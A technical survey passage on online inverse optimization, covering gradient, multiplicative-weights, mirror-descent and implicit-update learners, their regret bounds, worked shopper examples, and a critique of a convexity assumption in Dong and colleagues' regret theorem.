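Suppose a shopper can take either one bag of coffee or two boxes of tea each week. A bag is worth 0.75 to her and a box 0.25. The learner knows that the two values are non-negative and sum to one, and starts with 0.5 for each. It recommends the tea, which it values at 1, over the coffee, which it values at 0.5, but she takes the coffee. With η = 0.1, the correction adds 0.1 to the value of coffee and subtracts 0.2 from that of tea, which gives (0.6, 0.3). The nearest pair that sums to one is (0.65, 0.35). The next week the learner still values the tea slightly more, at 0.70 against 0.65, and she takes the coffee again. A second correction gives (0.8, 0.2). From then on the learner recommends coffee, and its estimate stays close to the true values of (0.75, 0.25) without reaching them.

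Why does this work when the learner never sees how much a mistake cost? Multiply the error in the estimate by the difference in decisions:

(θ_t − θ_true)ᵀ(x_t − y_t) = θ_tᵀ(x_t − y_t) + θ_trueᵀ(y_t − x_t).

The first term on the right is the suboptimality loss, which cannot be negative because x_t is the best option under θ_t. The second is the shortfall, which cannot be negative because y_t is the best option under θ_true. In the shopper's first week they are 0.5 and 0.25. Whenever either is positive, a small enough step towards y_t − x_t brings the estimate closer to θ_true. More precisely,

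‖θ_{t+1} − θ_true‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_true‖² − 2η(θ_t − θ_true)ᵀ(x_t − y_t) + η²‖x_t − y_t‖².

The two sides would be equal without the return to Θ, and that return cannot increase the distance to θ_true, which lies in Θ.

Let L be the largest distance between two points of Θ, and K the largest distance between two options in the same round. When we add up the inequality over T rounds, all the squared distances to θ_true cancel except the first and the last, which leaves

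Σ_t (θ_t − θ_true)ᵀ(x_t − y_t) ≤ L²/(2η) + ηTK²/2.

Reducing the step size η increases the first term and decreases the second. The bound is smallest at η = L/(K√T), where it equals LK√T. Since neither part of the sum can be negative, the total suboptimality loss and the cumulative shortfall are each at most LK√T. The bound on each one's average per round falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. If the learner does not know T in advance, it can use the step size L/(K√t) in round t, which multiplies the bound by 1.5.

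Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) restate this argument in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* and note that the sum on the left also bounds the regret in suboptimality loss from above. This holds because x_t − y_t is a slope of that loss at θ_t, so the method is ordinary gradient descent on the loss, and the bound on the shortfall follows without a separate argument.

That second guarantee also removes the need for normalization to exclude the zero objective, which is a trivial solution in batch methods based on the suboptimality loss. A learner that holds θ_t = 0 has no suboptimality loss, but its shortfall still counts towards the bound, and the estimate moves away from zero as soon as a recommendation differs from the expert's choice.

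The proof requires only that the expert's choice be at least as good as the learner's recommendation by the expert's own criterion, as Gupta and colleagues observe for the same two inequalities.

The sum compares the learner with θ_true, which is usually not the best fixed choice for the linear loss θᵀ(x_t − y_t). If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the best fixed choice in hindsight puts all the weight on whichever good the learner under-recommended most in total. Bärmann and colleagues call a comparison with this choice "rather meaningless", so they use θ_true instead.

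### Integer decisions and changing tastes

The learner only needs a solver that returns the best option for a given θ. The method uses neither KKT conditions nor dual vectors, and the proof does not require the options to form a convex set. The options can therefore be yes-or-no purchases or delivery tours, even though strong duality fails for them. When Θ is a ball, each round requires solving one forward problem plus arithmetic proportional to the number d of unknown weights, according to *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026). The computation per round does not grow with the number of past rounds.

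The forward problem can itself be hard to solve. If the solver returns an option whose value under θ_t is within ε of the best, the suboptimality term can be as low as −ε, and the bound on the cumulative shortfall rises to LK√T + εT. A fixed solver error therefore leaves an average shortfall of up to ε that more data will not remove.

The expert's objective may also drift. If it moves a total distance of at most R over the run, the regret against the moving target is of order R√T, by a general result on gradient descent that Bärmann and colleagues apply. They tested this kind of learning on a simplified map of Chicago, where the learner had to infer travel times from the routes of 60 simulated drivers. When the times on the busiest 5% of road segments rose gradually to twice their normal level and fell again, the recommendations were hardly worse than with constant times. When the same segments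 suddenly became a thousand times slower, the errors spiked and then declined quickly, but the average error after 60 drivers was still about eight times as high as with constant times.

### Multiplicative weights

Bärmann and colleagues also give a version for weights that are non-negative and sum to one. The learner starts with equal weights and multiplies each of them by

1 − η(x_t − y_t)ᵢ / maxⱼ |(x_t − y_t)ⱼ|,

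then rescales the weights to sum to one. In the shopper's first week, with η = 0.1, the factors are 1.05 for coffee and 0.9 for tea, so the new weights are about 0.54 and 0.46. No projection is necessary, because the weights stay positive.

The bound for multiplicative weights is 2K_∞√(T ln d), where K_∞ is the largest difference between two options in any single component. It grows much more slowly with the number of goods than the gradient descent bound. With 1,000 goods and yes-or-no purchases, K_∞ is 1 but K can be √1000 ≈ 32, which gives bounds of about 5√T for multiplicative weights and 45√T for gradient descent.

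The gap may not appear in practice. In the earlier simulation of a customer and 1,000 goods, the average total error after 100 rounds was 0.03 for multiplicative weights, and 0.03 and 0.02 for two versions of gradient descent. Gradient descent can also learn both positive and negative weights, such as those of a delivery company that earns revenue from customers and incurs costs on roads.

### Mirror descent and objectives with other terms

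Chen and Kılınç-Karzan show that both methods are special cases of mirror descent, and they extend the guarantee to objectives of the form f₁(x, u) + f₂(θ, u) + θᵀc(x), which the expert now minimizes. The correction uses the difference in features, s_t = c(y_t) − c(x_t), which is the gradient of their simple loss. The update is

θ_{t+1} = the θ ∈ Θ that minimizes η s_tᵀθ + V(θ, θ_t),

V(θ, θ_t) = ω(θ) − ω(θ_t) − ∇ω(θ_t)ᵀ(θ − θ_t).

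Here ω is a strongly convex function that the learner chooses, and V, the Bregman distance, is the gap at θ between ω and its tangent at θ_t. If ω is ½‖θ‖², then V is half the squared distance and the update is gradient descent. If ω is Σᵢ θᵢ ln θᵢ and the weights sum to one, the update multiplies each weight by exp(−η s_tᵢ) and rescales, a close variant of the multiplicative method above. The regret in simple loss is at most G√(2ΩT), where G is an upper bound on the size of s_t and Ω is the largest Bregman distance from the starting point to any candidate.

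When the observed decisions are optimal, this also limits the total suboptimality loss and the cumulative shortfall, as explained in the section on losses. For strongly convex objectives over a convex set, it limits the total prediction loss too, so the learner's recommendations approach the expert's actual decisions on average. The bound for linear objectives does not guarantee this. With noisy records, θ_true may not minimize these losses, and the argument no longer holds.

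For some strongly convex problems, √T is far too pessimistic. Suppose the expert minimizes h(x, u) − θ_trueᵀx over a convex set, where h is γ-strongly convex, and the records are exact. The suboptimality loss and the shortfall are then each at least (γ/2)‖x_t − y_t‖², so their sum is at least γ‖x_t − y_t‖². If we put this into the inequality for gradient descent with a constant step η = γ, we get

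‖θ_{t+1} − θ_true‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ_true‖² − γ(suboptimality loss + shortfall in round t).

The squared distance starts at no more than L² and cannot become negative, so the two losses together never exceed L²/γ, however long the run. This is why the totals stayed finite for the person with the cap of 1. Linear objectives have γ = 0, so improving on √T requires other methods, which a later section describes.

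### From online to batch and back

Now suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The estimate θ_t depends only on the first t − 1 draws, so observation t is as new to it as any future observation would be. Its average loss in round t is therefore its expected loss on fresh data. If the learner picks one of its T estimates at random, then

expected loss of the random estimate ≤ lowest expected loss in Θ + (expected regret)/T.

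An online method can thus be used as a batch method with a guarantee on new data. For a convex loss, the average of the T estimates does at least as well as a randomly chosen one. Bärmann and colleagues state the guarantee for this average under the suboptimality loss, with an error of order 1/√T. In their experiment, however, the average of the first 100 estimates led to much worse decisions over the next 900 rounds than the 100th estimate did. That was a single run, but there is good reason to discard the early estimates when the starting point is poor.

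The learner can also apply this method to a stored data set by drawing observations at random with replacement. The expected loss on each draw is then the average loss that the batch problem minimizes. For linear objectives, gradient descent needs about (LK/ε)² draws to get within ε of the lowest average suboptimality loss in expectation, and each draw requires solving one forward problem. With LK = 2 and ε = 0.02, that is about 10,000 forward problems, regardless of the data set's size.

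By the same conversion, if an online method had regret of order √T in prediction loss on every forward problem and took polynomial time per round, it would also approximately solve the batch problem that Aswani and colleagues proved NP-hard. Such a method may still exist, because approximate solutions can be easier to find than exact ones, but it would be surprising to find one without extra assumptions or computationally heavy updates.

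### Refitting to all past decisions

A learner with enough computing power could solve the batch problem again after every round and use the result as its next estimate. An opponent can make this strategy, called follow-the-leader, fail every time, even though it may seem safer than a single gradient step.

Bärmann and colleagues give an example, restated here with coffee and tea. Each week, a shopper who values only coffee can have one bag of coffee, some tea, or a mixture of the two, and she always takes the coffee. The amount of tea on offer is 1 box in the first week, 1.5 in the second, 1.75 in the third, and so on towards 2. The learner's first estimate puts all the weight on tea. After that, it picks the estimate with the most weight on tea that still explains every past choice. In the second week this estimate is 0.5 for each good, which makes 1.5 boxes of tea look better than a bag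 of coffee. Each later offer contains just enough extra tea that the new estimate again favors tea, so the learner chooses tea and loses the full value of a bag of coffee every week.

Any estimate with less than a third of the weight on tea would have been right every week. The learner goes wrong because it keeps choosing an estimate on the edge of the set that fits the data, as in the cook's problem. Adding a strongly convex penalty to the batch problem prevents this and restores a regret bound of order √T.

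When the signals are independent draws, refitting works much better. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study experts whose decisions are exactly optimal for a weighted sum of d known features. The learner picks the θ that minimizes some convex function among all those that explain the N decisions seen so far. On a fresh signal, the expert's decision fails to be optimal under this estimate with an expected probability of at most

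d/(N + 1).

This follows from a counting argument. Each decision constrains θ, and in a convex problem with d unknowns, at most d of the constraints would change the solution if removed. If we fit N + 1 decisions, then remove one at random and refit, the new estimate can fail on the removed decision only if it was one of those d, which has probability at most d/(N + 1). With 10 features, the expected failure rate is therefore at most 10% after 99 decisions and 1% after 999. Fatemi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with a chosen probability. After 1,000 decisions, the failure rate is below 2.6% with 95% confidence.

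Such an estimate may still make many options tie for best, so the researchers use a version of the incenter estimate. The bounds then apply to the event that the expert's decision is the only optimal one. This also requires the set of θ that fit the data to have an interior, which it always does if there are finitely many options and the expert's best one is unique. In simulations with 15 options and up to 300 decisions, the error rate fell roughly like 1/N, and the incenter had the lowest error for 5, 10 and 20 features.

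If the learner refits the incenter in each round, its expected shortfall in round t is at most proportional to d/t. Over T rounds, this gives a bound on the expected cumulative shortfall of order d(1 + ln(T/d)), multiplied by the length of θ_true and by B, the largest distance between the features of two options. If θ_true has length 1, d = 10 and T is a million, this comes to about 125B, whereas the gradient-descent bound with L = 2 is 2,000B. However, the learner must store every decision and solve a growing convex problem in each round, and the guarantee requires independent signals and noise-free decisions.

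Fatemi and colleagues show that with N decisions, no method can guarantee an error rate below the order of d/N on every problem. The hardest problem may differ for each N, however, so this result does not give a lower bound on the cumulative shortfall. They also construct a single problem on which the expected cumulative shortfall is at least d ln((T + 1)/(d + 1)), but this bound applies only to learners that refit by choosing the θ farthest in a fixed direction among those that explain the data. It does not cover learners that use the incenter. More recent methods for linear objectives keep the cumulative shortfall below a limit that does not depend on T, even when an opponent chooses the options, so the logarithmic growth comes from that way of refitting rather than from the problem itself.

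## Implicit updates: how they work and when their guarantee holds

The gradient methods of the previous section correct an estimate using the slope of a loss at that estimate. Dong and colleagues instead use the whole loss on the newest pair. After round t, the learner computes

θ_{t+1} = the θ ∈ Θ that minimizes ½‖θ − θ_t‖² + η_t ℓ_t(θ), where ℓ_t is the prediction loss, the squared distance from y_t to the predicted decision.

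The first term keeps the new estimate close to the old one, and the second favors estimates that better explain the newest decision. The step size η_t sets the balance between them and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so later decisions move the estimate less.

When ℓ_t is differentiable and the minimum lies inside Θ, the new estimate satisfies

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t∇ℓ_t(θ_{t+1}).

This looks like a gradient step, except that the gradient is taken at the new estimate, θ_{t+1}. The update is called implicit because θ_{t+1} appears on both sides of the equation. Optimization researchers call this a proximal step and trace it to a 1965 paper by Moreau. Kivinen and Warmuth brought it into online learning in 1997.

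### What the learner computes in each round

The algorithm of Dong and colleagues has four steps per round:

1. Receive the signal u_t and the observed decision y_t.
2. Compute the prediction loss of the current estimate θ_t.
3. If the loss is zero, or below a small threshold, keep θ_t.
4. Otherwise, set η_t and solve the minimization problem above.

Step 4 is a bilevel program, because the predicted decision must itself solve the forward problem. Suppose the forward problem is to minimize ½xᵀQx + θᵀx subject to Ax ≥ u_t, with Q and A known. Replacing it by its KKT conditions, with a binary variable for each constraint as in the batch problem, gives

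minimize ½‖θ − θ_t‖² + η_t‖y_t − x‖² over θ ∈ Θ, x, μ and z

subject to Qx + θ − Aᵀμ = 0, 0 ≤ μ ≤ Mz, 0 ≤ Ax − u_t ≤ M(1 − z), z binary.

This is a mixed-integer second-order cone program, which commercial solvers accept. If the binary variables are fixed and Θ is described by linear constraints, the remaining problem is an easy convex quadratic program.

For the shopper with ten products, each update has 11 binary variables no matter how many weeks have passed, while the batch problem for 1,000 decisions has 11,000. But the update can still become hard as the number of products grows. With 50 products, it has 51 binary variables and up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations to try.

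The first estimate can be arbitrary, but the starting point can matter a great deal for this loss. Dong and colleagues also describe a warm start, in which a learner with some old data picks the θ that minimizes the KKT residuals on those data. This problem is convex when the constraints are known and the objective is linear in θ. Noise in the old data can bias the estimate (see the section on batch methods), but it only has to be a reasonable starting point.

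### Implicit and explicit steps side by side

Take the one-variable example again, with a current estimate of θ_t = 1, a cap of 3 and a record of y = 2.5. For θ between 0 and 3 the predicted decision is θ itself, so the implicit update minimizes ½(θ − 1)² + η(2.5 − θ)², which gives

θ_{t+1} = 1 + (2η/(1 + 2η)) × (2.5 − 1).

The slope of the loss at θ_t = 1 is −3, so the explicit update gives 1 + 3η.

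| Step size η | Implicit update | Explicit update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.36 | 16 |

The implicit and explicit updates nearly agree for small steps, but for large steps the implicit update approaches 2.5 without passing it, while the explicit update overshoots. At θ = 16 the predicted decision is the cap of 3, and small changes in θ don't affect it, so the slope is zero. An explicit learner would then stay at 16 until a cap above 16 appeared, unless the boundary of Θ had stopped it before it reached 16.

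In *Implicit Online Learning*, Kulis and Bartlett (2010) found the same damping in linear regression, where the implicit update is a gradient step with η replaced by η/(1 + η‖a‖²) for an input vector a. Larger inputs reduce the step size, which may explain why implicit updates were less sensitive to data scaling in their experiments.

An implicit step also never increases the loss on the newest pair, because the learner could always have kept θ_t. This guarantee holds even if the loss is not convex, but it does not cover the loss on earlier pairs.

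The difference between the two kinds of update disappears when the loss is linear. If ℓ_t(θ) = sᵀθ plus a constant, then

½‖θ − θ_t‖² + η sᵀθ = ½‖θ − (θ_t − ηs)‖² + a constant,

so the minimizer is the point of Θ nearest to θ_t − ηs. That is exactly projected gradient descent. The simple loss of Chen and Kılınç-Karzan is linear, so their "implicit" method with squared Euclidean distance is a gradient method under another name. When it performs differently from their mirror descent method, the cause must be the way each measures distance or sets its step size.

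### The regret bound

The regret theorem of Dong and colleagues assumes that the constraints are known, that Θ is convex, and that the following constants exist:

- D, a bound on the length of any candidate θ;
- B and R, bounds on the length of any feasible decision and any observed decision;
- λ > 0, the strong convexity of the objective in x;
- κ, which limits how strongly θ affects the objective: the difference f(x, u, θ₁) − f(x, u, θ₂) changes by at most κ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖‖x − z‖ when the decision changes from x to z.

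There is one further assumption, number 3.3 in the paper, whose purpose is to make the prediction loss convex in θ. Under all of these, the step size η_t = Dλ/(2√2(B + R)κ√t) gives

R_T ≤ (4√2(B + R)Dκ/λ)√T.

The proof starts by showing that a small change in θ causes only a small change in the loss. Let x₁ and x₂ be the optimal decisions under θ₁ and θ₂. By strong convexity, choosing x₂ under θ₁ costs at least (λ/2)‖x₁ − x₂‖² more than choosing x₁, and the reverse mistake under θ₂ costs at least as much. The sum of the two extra costs is at most κ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖‖x₁ − x₂‖, by the definition of κ. Therefore

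‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ (κ/λ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Dong and colleagues use a more general perturbation result, which gives twice this bound. The loss changes by at most 2(B + R) times the change in the decision, so it is Lipschitz in θ with constant G = 4(B + R)κ/λ, meaning that it changes by at most G times the distance θ moves.

Next comes a comparison with the best fixed estimate θ* within a single round. If ℓ_t is convex, the function that the update minimizes curves upward at least as fast as ½‖θ − θ_{t+1}‖² around its minimum. This implies

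ℓ_t(θ_{t+1}) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ (‖θ_t − θ*‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖²)/(2η_t).

The learner's actual loss is ℓ_t(θ_t), since it made its prediction before the update. That exceeds ℓ_t(θ_{t+1}) by at most G‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖. Adding the two inequalities and taking the worst possible length of the step gives

ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ (‖θ_t − θ*‖² − ‖θ_{t+1} − θ*‖²)/(2η_t) + η_tG²/2.

Kulis and Bartlett prove a more general form of this bound, which allows other measures of distance, and Dong and colleagues build on it.

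Finally, we add up the rounds. The terms η_tG²/2 sum to order √T. The squared distances would cancel except for the first and last if the step size were constant, but because it shrinks, they leave a remainder that can be as large as 2D²/η_T, which also grows like √T. The published proof treats this remainder as a constant. A general theorem for implicit updates in Chen and Kılınç-Karzan includes it, and for the same step size gives a constant of 8√2 instead of 4√2. The √T rate still holds, and the published constant does too if we use the sharper bound κ/λ derived above and double the step size.

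### Average loss can converge while the estimate does not

Dong and colleagues combine the regret bound with the batch consistency result of Aswani, Shen and Siddiq. If the pairs are independent draws from one distribution and the observed decisions have finite variance, then

(1/T) Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) converges in probability to the lowest expected loss of any θ in Θ.

If the model is right and the noise has mean zero and is independent of the signal and the optimal decision, this limit is the variance of the noise. In the simulation with ten products, each recorded quantity is off by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, so the average loss should approach 10 × 0.25²/3 ≈ 0.208.

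The theorem's guarantee covers the average loss and doesn't ensure that the learner recovers θ. In the earlier example, where the cap is 1 every day, if the candidates for θ run from 1 to 5, they all have the same loss. An implicit learner that starts at 5 therefore stays there, even though all the assumptions hold.

Under the same assumptions, the average of θ₁, …, θ_T converges to θ_true if the parameter is identifiable, meaning that θ_true is the only minimizer of the expected loss. This holds because the loss is convex, so the expected loss of the average approaches the minimum by the online-to-batch argument of the previous section.

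### When is the prediction loss convex?

All of this depends on convexity, and the section on losses showed that the prediction loss is not convex in general. Assumption 3.3 is meant to rule out the bad cases. Write x(θ) for the optimal decision under θ at a given signal. For every signal, every two candidates θ₁ and θ₂, and all weights α, β ≥ 0 with α + β = 1, the assumption requires

‖αx(θ₁) + βx(θ₂) − x(αθ₁ + βθ₂)‖ ≤ αβ‖x(θ₁) − x(θ₂)‖/(2(B + R)).

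In words, the decision under an average of two parameters must be very close to the average of the two decisions.

The norm on the right should be squared. In the proof, Dong and colleagues show that

αℓ(θ₁) + βℓ(θ₂) − ℓ(αθ₁ + βθ₂) ≥ αβ‖x(θ₁) − x(θ₂)‖² − 2(B + R) × (the left side of the assumption).

Convexity requires the right side to be nonnegative, and the assumption guarantees this only if it contains the squared norm. The units also suggest that the squared norm belongs there. If decisions are in kilograms, so are B and R, and the assumption's left side is then in kilograms, but its right side, as printed, has no unit.

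The slip matters because the printed condition can hold when the loss is not convex. Suppose a person chooses x between 0 and ¼ to minimize ½x² − ¼θ²x, where θ is between 0 and 1. The optimal decision is θ²/4, and with B = R = ¼ the printed condition holds for every pair of candidates. If the observed decision is ¼, the loss is about 0.063 at θ = 0, 0.035 at θ = ½ and 0 at θ = 1. A convex loss with the same endpoint values could be at most their average, about 0.031, at θ = ½.

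The paper's only example of a problem that satisfies the corrected condition is a quadratic objective, ½xᵀQx + (θ + u)ᵀx, whose minimum lies strictly inside the feasible region for every signal. The optimal decision is then −Q⁻¹(θ + u), which is linear in θ apart from a constant, so the left side of the assumption is zero. But the constraints do not affect the decision in this example, so fitting θ is ordinary linear regression and does not require inverse optimization.

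The assumption fails once a constraint binds for some candidates and not for others. In the one-variable example with a cap of 3, take θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 4 with equal weights. The two decisions are 2 and 3, which average 2.5, but the decision for θ = 3 is 3. The gap is therefore 0.5, while the assumption with B = R = 3 allows a gap of only about 0.02. Squaring the norm makes no difference here because the two decisions are 1 apart.

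The same thing happens for any strongly convex quadratic objective with linear constraints. The optimal decision is then a piecewise linear function of θ, with a kink wherever the set of binding constraints changes. For two candidates a small distance δ apart on either side of a kink, the left side is proportional to δ and the right side, where the norm is squared, is proportional to δ², so the left side is larger when δ is small enough. For this class of problems, the assumption therefore holds only if there are no kinks in Θ.

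The shopper in Dong and colleagues' simulation does not meet this condition. Under her true parameters, she would buy half a unit of each of the ten products if she had no budget limit. At an average price of 15, that costs 75, but her budget is 40. The budget therefore binds under the true parameters but not under a candidate close to zero, where she buys almost nothing, so there is a kink somewhere between the two. The algorithm still learned her utility function well, but this success is not evidence for the theorem because the theorem's condition does not hold.

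A loss with a kink can still be convex. In the one-variable example with a cap of 3, a record of 3 gives a loss that falls until θ = 3 and is flat afterwards, which is convex over non-negative candidates. If the record is below 3, the loss is not convex, because it rises as θ approaches 3 and then levels off. The harmful case is therefore when the candidate makes the constraint bind but the record suggests that it did not. This will be common with noisy records, even if the constraint binds in every round.

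### How an implicit learner gets stuck

What happens to the algorithm when the loss is not convex? Suppose the estimate is θ_t = −1, the cap is 3 and the record is 2.5. Every θ of zero or less predicts a decision of 0, so the loss is flat at 6.25 there. An explicit step would not move at all. The implicit update can jump across the flat region, but only if the improvement is worth the distance:

- staying at −1 costs 6.25η;
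- moving to the best θ between 0 and 3 costs 12.25η/(1 + 2η), once the distance is included.

Moving lowers the update's objective only if 1 + 2η > 1.96, that is, if η is above 0.48. The learner therefore jumps to 0.75 at η = 0.5 but stays where it is at η = 0.47.

With η_t = 1/√t, the step size is 0.5 in round 4 and about 0.45 in round 5. A learner that still holds −1 in round 5 will therefore never move from it if the same observation keeps repeating. This could easily happen. Suppose the cap is 0.5 in the first four rounds and the person takes 0.5 each time. Predicting 0 gives a loss of only 0.25, and the learner would need η above 4 to move. From round 5 on, the cap is 3 and the record is 2.5, so the learner loses 6.25 in every round. The estimate θ = 2.5 would have had no loss in any round, so the regret grows in proportion to T.

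The theorem's step size can be even smaller. With D = 5 and B = R = 3, it starts at about 0.29, so the learner would be stuck at −1 even if the first record were 2.5.

Overestimates can be harder to correct. If θ_t = 10, the cap is 3 and the person takes 2, the learner predicts 3 and has a loss of only 1, but to do better it would have to move almost 8 units, which requires η above 31.5. A higher cap could help. With a cap of 12, the learner would predict 10 and the loss would no longer be flat around its estimate. Changing the cap doesn't help when the estimate is negative, because the learner still predicts 0.

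The suboptimality loss is not flat at the estimate of −1, so a gradient step of size 1/√5 on that loss in round 5 would move the estimate to about 0.12.

### What the assumption implies for batch methods

If Assumption 3.3 holds in its corrected form, the loss on each pair is convex in θ. The average loss over any number of pairs is then also convex, so the batch problem is convex. The NP-hardness of batch fitting is a main reason for wanting an online method, but it does not apply to the problems the theorem covers.

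The theorem is also not a reason to prefer implicit updates to explicit ones. Projected gradient descent also has regret of order √T on any convex Lipschitz loss, and it requires solving the forward problem and computing the solution's sensitivity to θ instead of solving an integer program. The integer program is useful precisely when the loss is not convex, because a solver can look beyond a flat region or a local minimum, but there is no regret bound in that case.

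A reviewer of Dong and colleagues' paper asked for a lower bound to show how tight the √T regret bound is. The bound is not tight in the one example where Dong and colleagues verify the assumption, because the loss there is strongly convex in θ, and Kulis and Bartlett prove that implicit updates can achieve regret of order log T on such losses.

### Criticism and possible replies

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan object that Assumption 3.3 is restrictive and hard to verify, and that it has been shown to hold only in a very specific case. The analysis above supports them. If anything, they understate the problem, because they require the unconstrained optimum to be feasible only for θ_true, whereas convexity over Θ requires something similar for every candidate. Dong and colleagues write that the assumption holds in many situations, but they give only the interior case.

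Chen and Kılınç-Karzan also construct an example in which the implicit learner never changes its estimate. A person chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize x + θc(x), where c(x) is −1 at x = 0 and zero everywhere else. The true θ is 0, so the person always chooses −1. A learner that starts at θ = 3 predicts 0. To predict correctly, it must move below 1, which increases the distance term by at least 2 but reduces the loss term by at most 1 when η_t = 1/t. It therefore stays at 3, and its regret after T rounds is T. Gradient steps on their simple loss move the estimate from 3 to 2, 3/2, 7/6 and 11/12, after which every prediction is correct.

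They acknowledge that this contrived example does not contradict the regret theorem, because the loss jumps at θ = 1 and is not Lipschitz. The forward problem isn't convex either. The one-variable example is a stronger objection, because it satisfies every condition of the theorem except Assumption 3.3 and the learner still gets stuck.

Dong and colleagues' algorithm applies to more problems than the alternatives do. It can estimate hidden constraints, such as a budget, and objectives that are not linear in θ, whereas the simple loss requires known constraints and an objective of a particular form. But the convexity proof does not automatically extend to these broader cases. For example, if the learner knows that θ = 2 and wants to infer the cap, the predicted decision is the smaller of 2 and the cap, which again has a kink.

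The other defence is that the theorem of Dong and colleagues allows noisy records. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan acknowledge that their proofs of guarantees for the suboptimality, estimate and prediction losses assume every record is exactly optimal.

For one important class of problems, we can close this gap without Assumption 3.3. Suppose the person minimizes h(x, u) − θᵀx over a known convex set, where h is γ-strongly convex, and the noise is bounded and has mean zero given the signal and the past. Then a gradient step on the simple loss is also a gradient step on the suboptimality loss. Because the suboptimality loss is convex for any records, the learner's regret on it is of order √T. As we showed in the section on batch methods, this noise adds only a constant to the expected suboptimality loss. In each round, the learner's expected excess loss over θ_true therefore equals its suboptimality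 loss without noise, which is at least γ/2 times the squared distance between the predicted and truly optimal decisions. The average of these squared distances therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T in expectation.

This covers noisy data and binding constraints, but not biased noise or objectives in which θ multiplies a curved function of the decision. Each update requires solving one forward problem and computing one projection.

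### Several objectives at once

Sometimes the decisions come from many people who share the same objectives but weigh them differently. Investors, for example, all want high returns and low risk, but some accept more risk than others. *Inverse Multiobjective Optimization Through Online Learning* (Dong and Zeng, 2020) adapts the implicit update to this case. The learner tries to infer the parameters θ of the shared objectives without observing how each person weighs them.

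A decision is efficient if no other feasible decision improves one objective without making another worse. The learner cannot predict which efficient decision a person will choose, so the loss is the squared distance from the observed decision to the nearest efficient one. The whole efficient set usually has no formula, so Dong and Zeng pick K sets of weights, find the best decision for each weighted sum of the objectives, and use the distance to the nearest of these K decisions as a surrogate loss.

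Each update then consists of K separate problems, one for each set of weights, and the learner keeps the best solution. The researchers also give a faster version, which first finds the set of weights that best explains the new decision under the current estimate, then solves only that problem. This approximation is reasonable if θ changes little in each round. They warn that updating on even two observations at once would be much harder.

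In a simulation with 1,000 investors and eight securities, the learner inferred the expected returns of five of the securities, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The error in the vector of returns fell from 0.127 with 6 or 11 sets of weights to 0.042 with 21 and 0.009 with 41. The learner also recovered the approximate distribution of the investors' attitudes to risk. In another simulation, it had trouble at the two ends of the efficient set, where the constraints lead people with different weights to nearly the same decision.

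Dong and Zeng prove a regret bound of the same form as before, but only for the exact distance to the efficient set, not for the surrogate loss their algorithms use. The convexity assumption now has two versions, either of which is supposed to be enough. One uses the same unsquared norm as the earlier paper. The other requires that if x₁ is efficient under one parameter and x₂ under another, then any weighted average of the two decisions is efficient under the same weighted average of the two parameters.

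Their example for the second version has the objectives x² − 2θ₁x and x² − 2θ₂x, with x between 0 and 10, so the efficient decisions are those between θ₁ and θ₂. They assume "without loss of generality" that θ₁ ≤ θ₂, but the assumption fails if Θ contains both orders. The parameters (0, 2) and (2, 0) both make every decision from 0 to 2 efficient, but at their average, (1, 1), only the decision 1 is efficient. If the observed decision is 0, the loss is 0 at both parameters and 1 halfway between them. Because the two objectives are interchangeable, a learner that does not fix their order in advance will face this problem whatever the data are. One of their simulations avoids the problem because the allowed ranges for the two objectives' parameters do not overlap.

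### Later theory of implicit updates

The √T bound of Kulis and Bartlett only matches what explicit methods already achieve, although implicit methods often do better in practice. Campolongo and Orabona (2020), in *Temporal Variability in Implicit Online Learning*, explain part of the difference. They measure how much the loss function changes between rounds by

V_T = Σ_{t ≥ 2} max over θ ∈ Θ of [ℓ_t(θ) − ℓ_{t−1}(θ)].

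For a constant step size η, the one-round inequality from the regret proof leads to

R_T ≤ ‖θ₁ − θ*‖²/(2η) + ℓ₁(θ₁) − ℓ_T(θ_{T+1}) + V_T.

V_T arises because the learner's loss in round t is ℓ_t(θ_t), and the update has already fitted θ_t to the previous round's loss. If the two losses are nearly the same, the learner does nearly as well as if it had seen the new decision in advance. When the loss never changes, V_T is zero and the regret stays below a constant. Campolongo and Orabona also give a method that does not require V_T in advance. It keeps the √T bound in the worst case, achieves regret of order V_T + 1 when the losses change slowly, and matches a lower bound that they prove.

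This result will rarely help much in inverse optimization. If θ ranges from 0 to 3, the cap is always 3, and the records alternate between 1.5 and 2.5, V_T grows by about 3 per round, so the new bound is far worse than √T. Changing prices have a similar effect. The losses stay nearly constant only if the same signal and decision keep recurring, in which case the learner has little left to learn.

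Campolongo and Orabona extended the analysis to a target that moves over time in *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning* (2021). Regret against this target is at most of order V_T or √(T(1 + P)), whichever is smaller, where P is the total distance the target moves. The moving target could represent a shopper's drifting tastes. *Online Saddle Point Problem and Online Convex-Concave Optimization* (2023) extends implicit updates to problems in which one party minimizes and another maximizes.

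In *Generalized Implicit Follow-The-Regularized-Leader*, Chen and Orabona (2023) apply the idea to methods that keep a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest estimate. At each step, the learner may replace the usual gradient with any vector that lowers the upper bound on its regret. One such vector is the gradient at the new estimate, which gives an implicit update. The guarantee is never worse than that of the explicit version, and one variant achieves the V_T bound with the same amount of computation as the method of Campolongo and Orabona. The regret bounds in this line of work assume convex losses, so in inverse optimization they apply to the suboptimality loss, but to the prediction loss only under a condition like Assumption 3.3.

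## Batch and online methods compared in experiments

The regret theorem of Dong and colleagues does not cover the shopper in their simulation, so the case for their method rests mainly on experiments. Experiments also supply most of the evidence that online methods are faster than batch methods. However, the learners in these experiments differ both in whether they process decisions one at a time or as a whole data set and in whether they minimize a convex loss or the prediction loss. A batch learner can also use a convex loss, so the speed of an online method is not by itself a reason to reject batch fitting.

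### A shopper, her budget and a transport network

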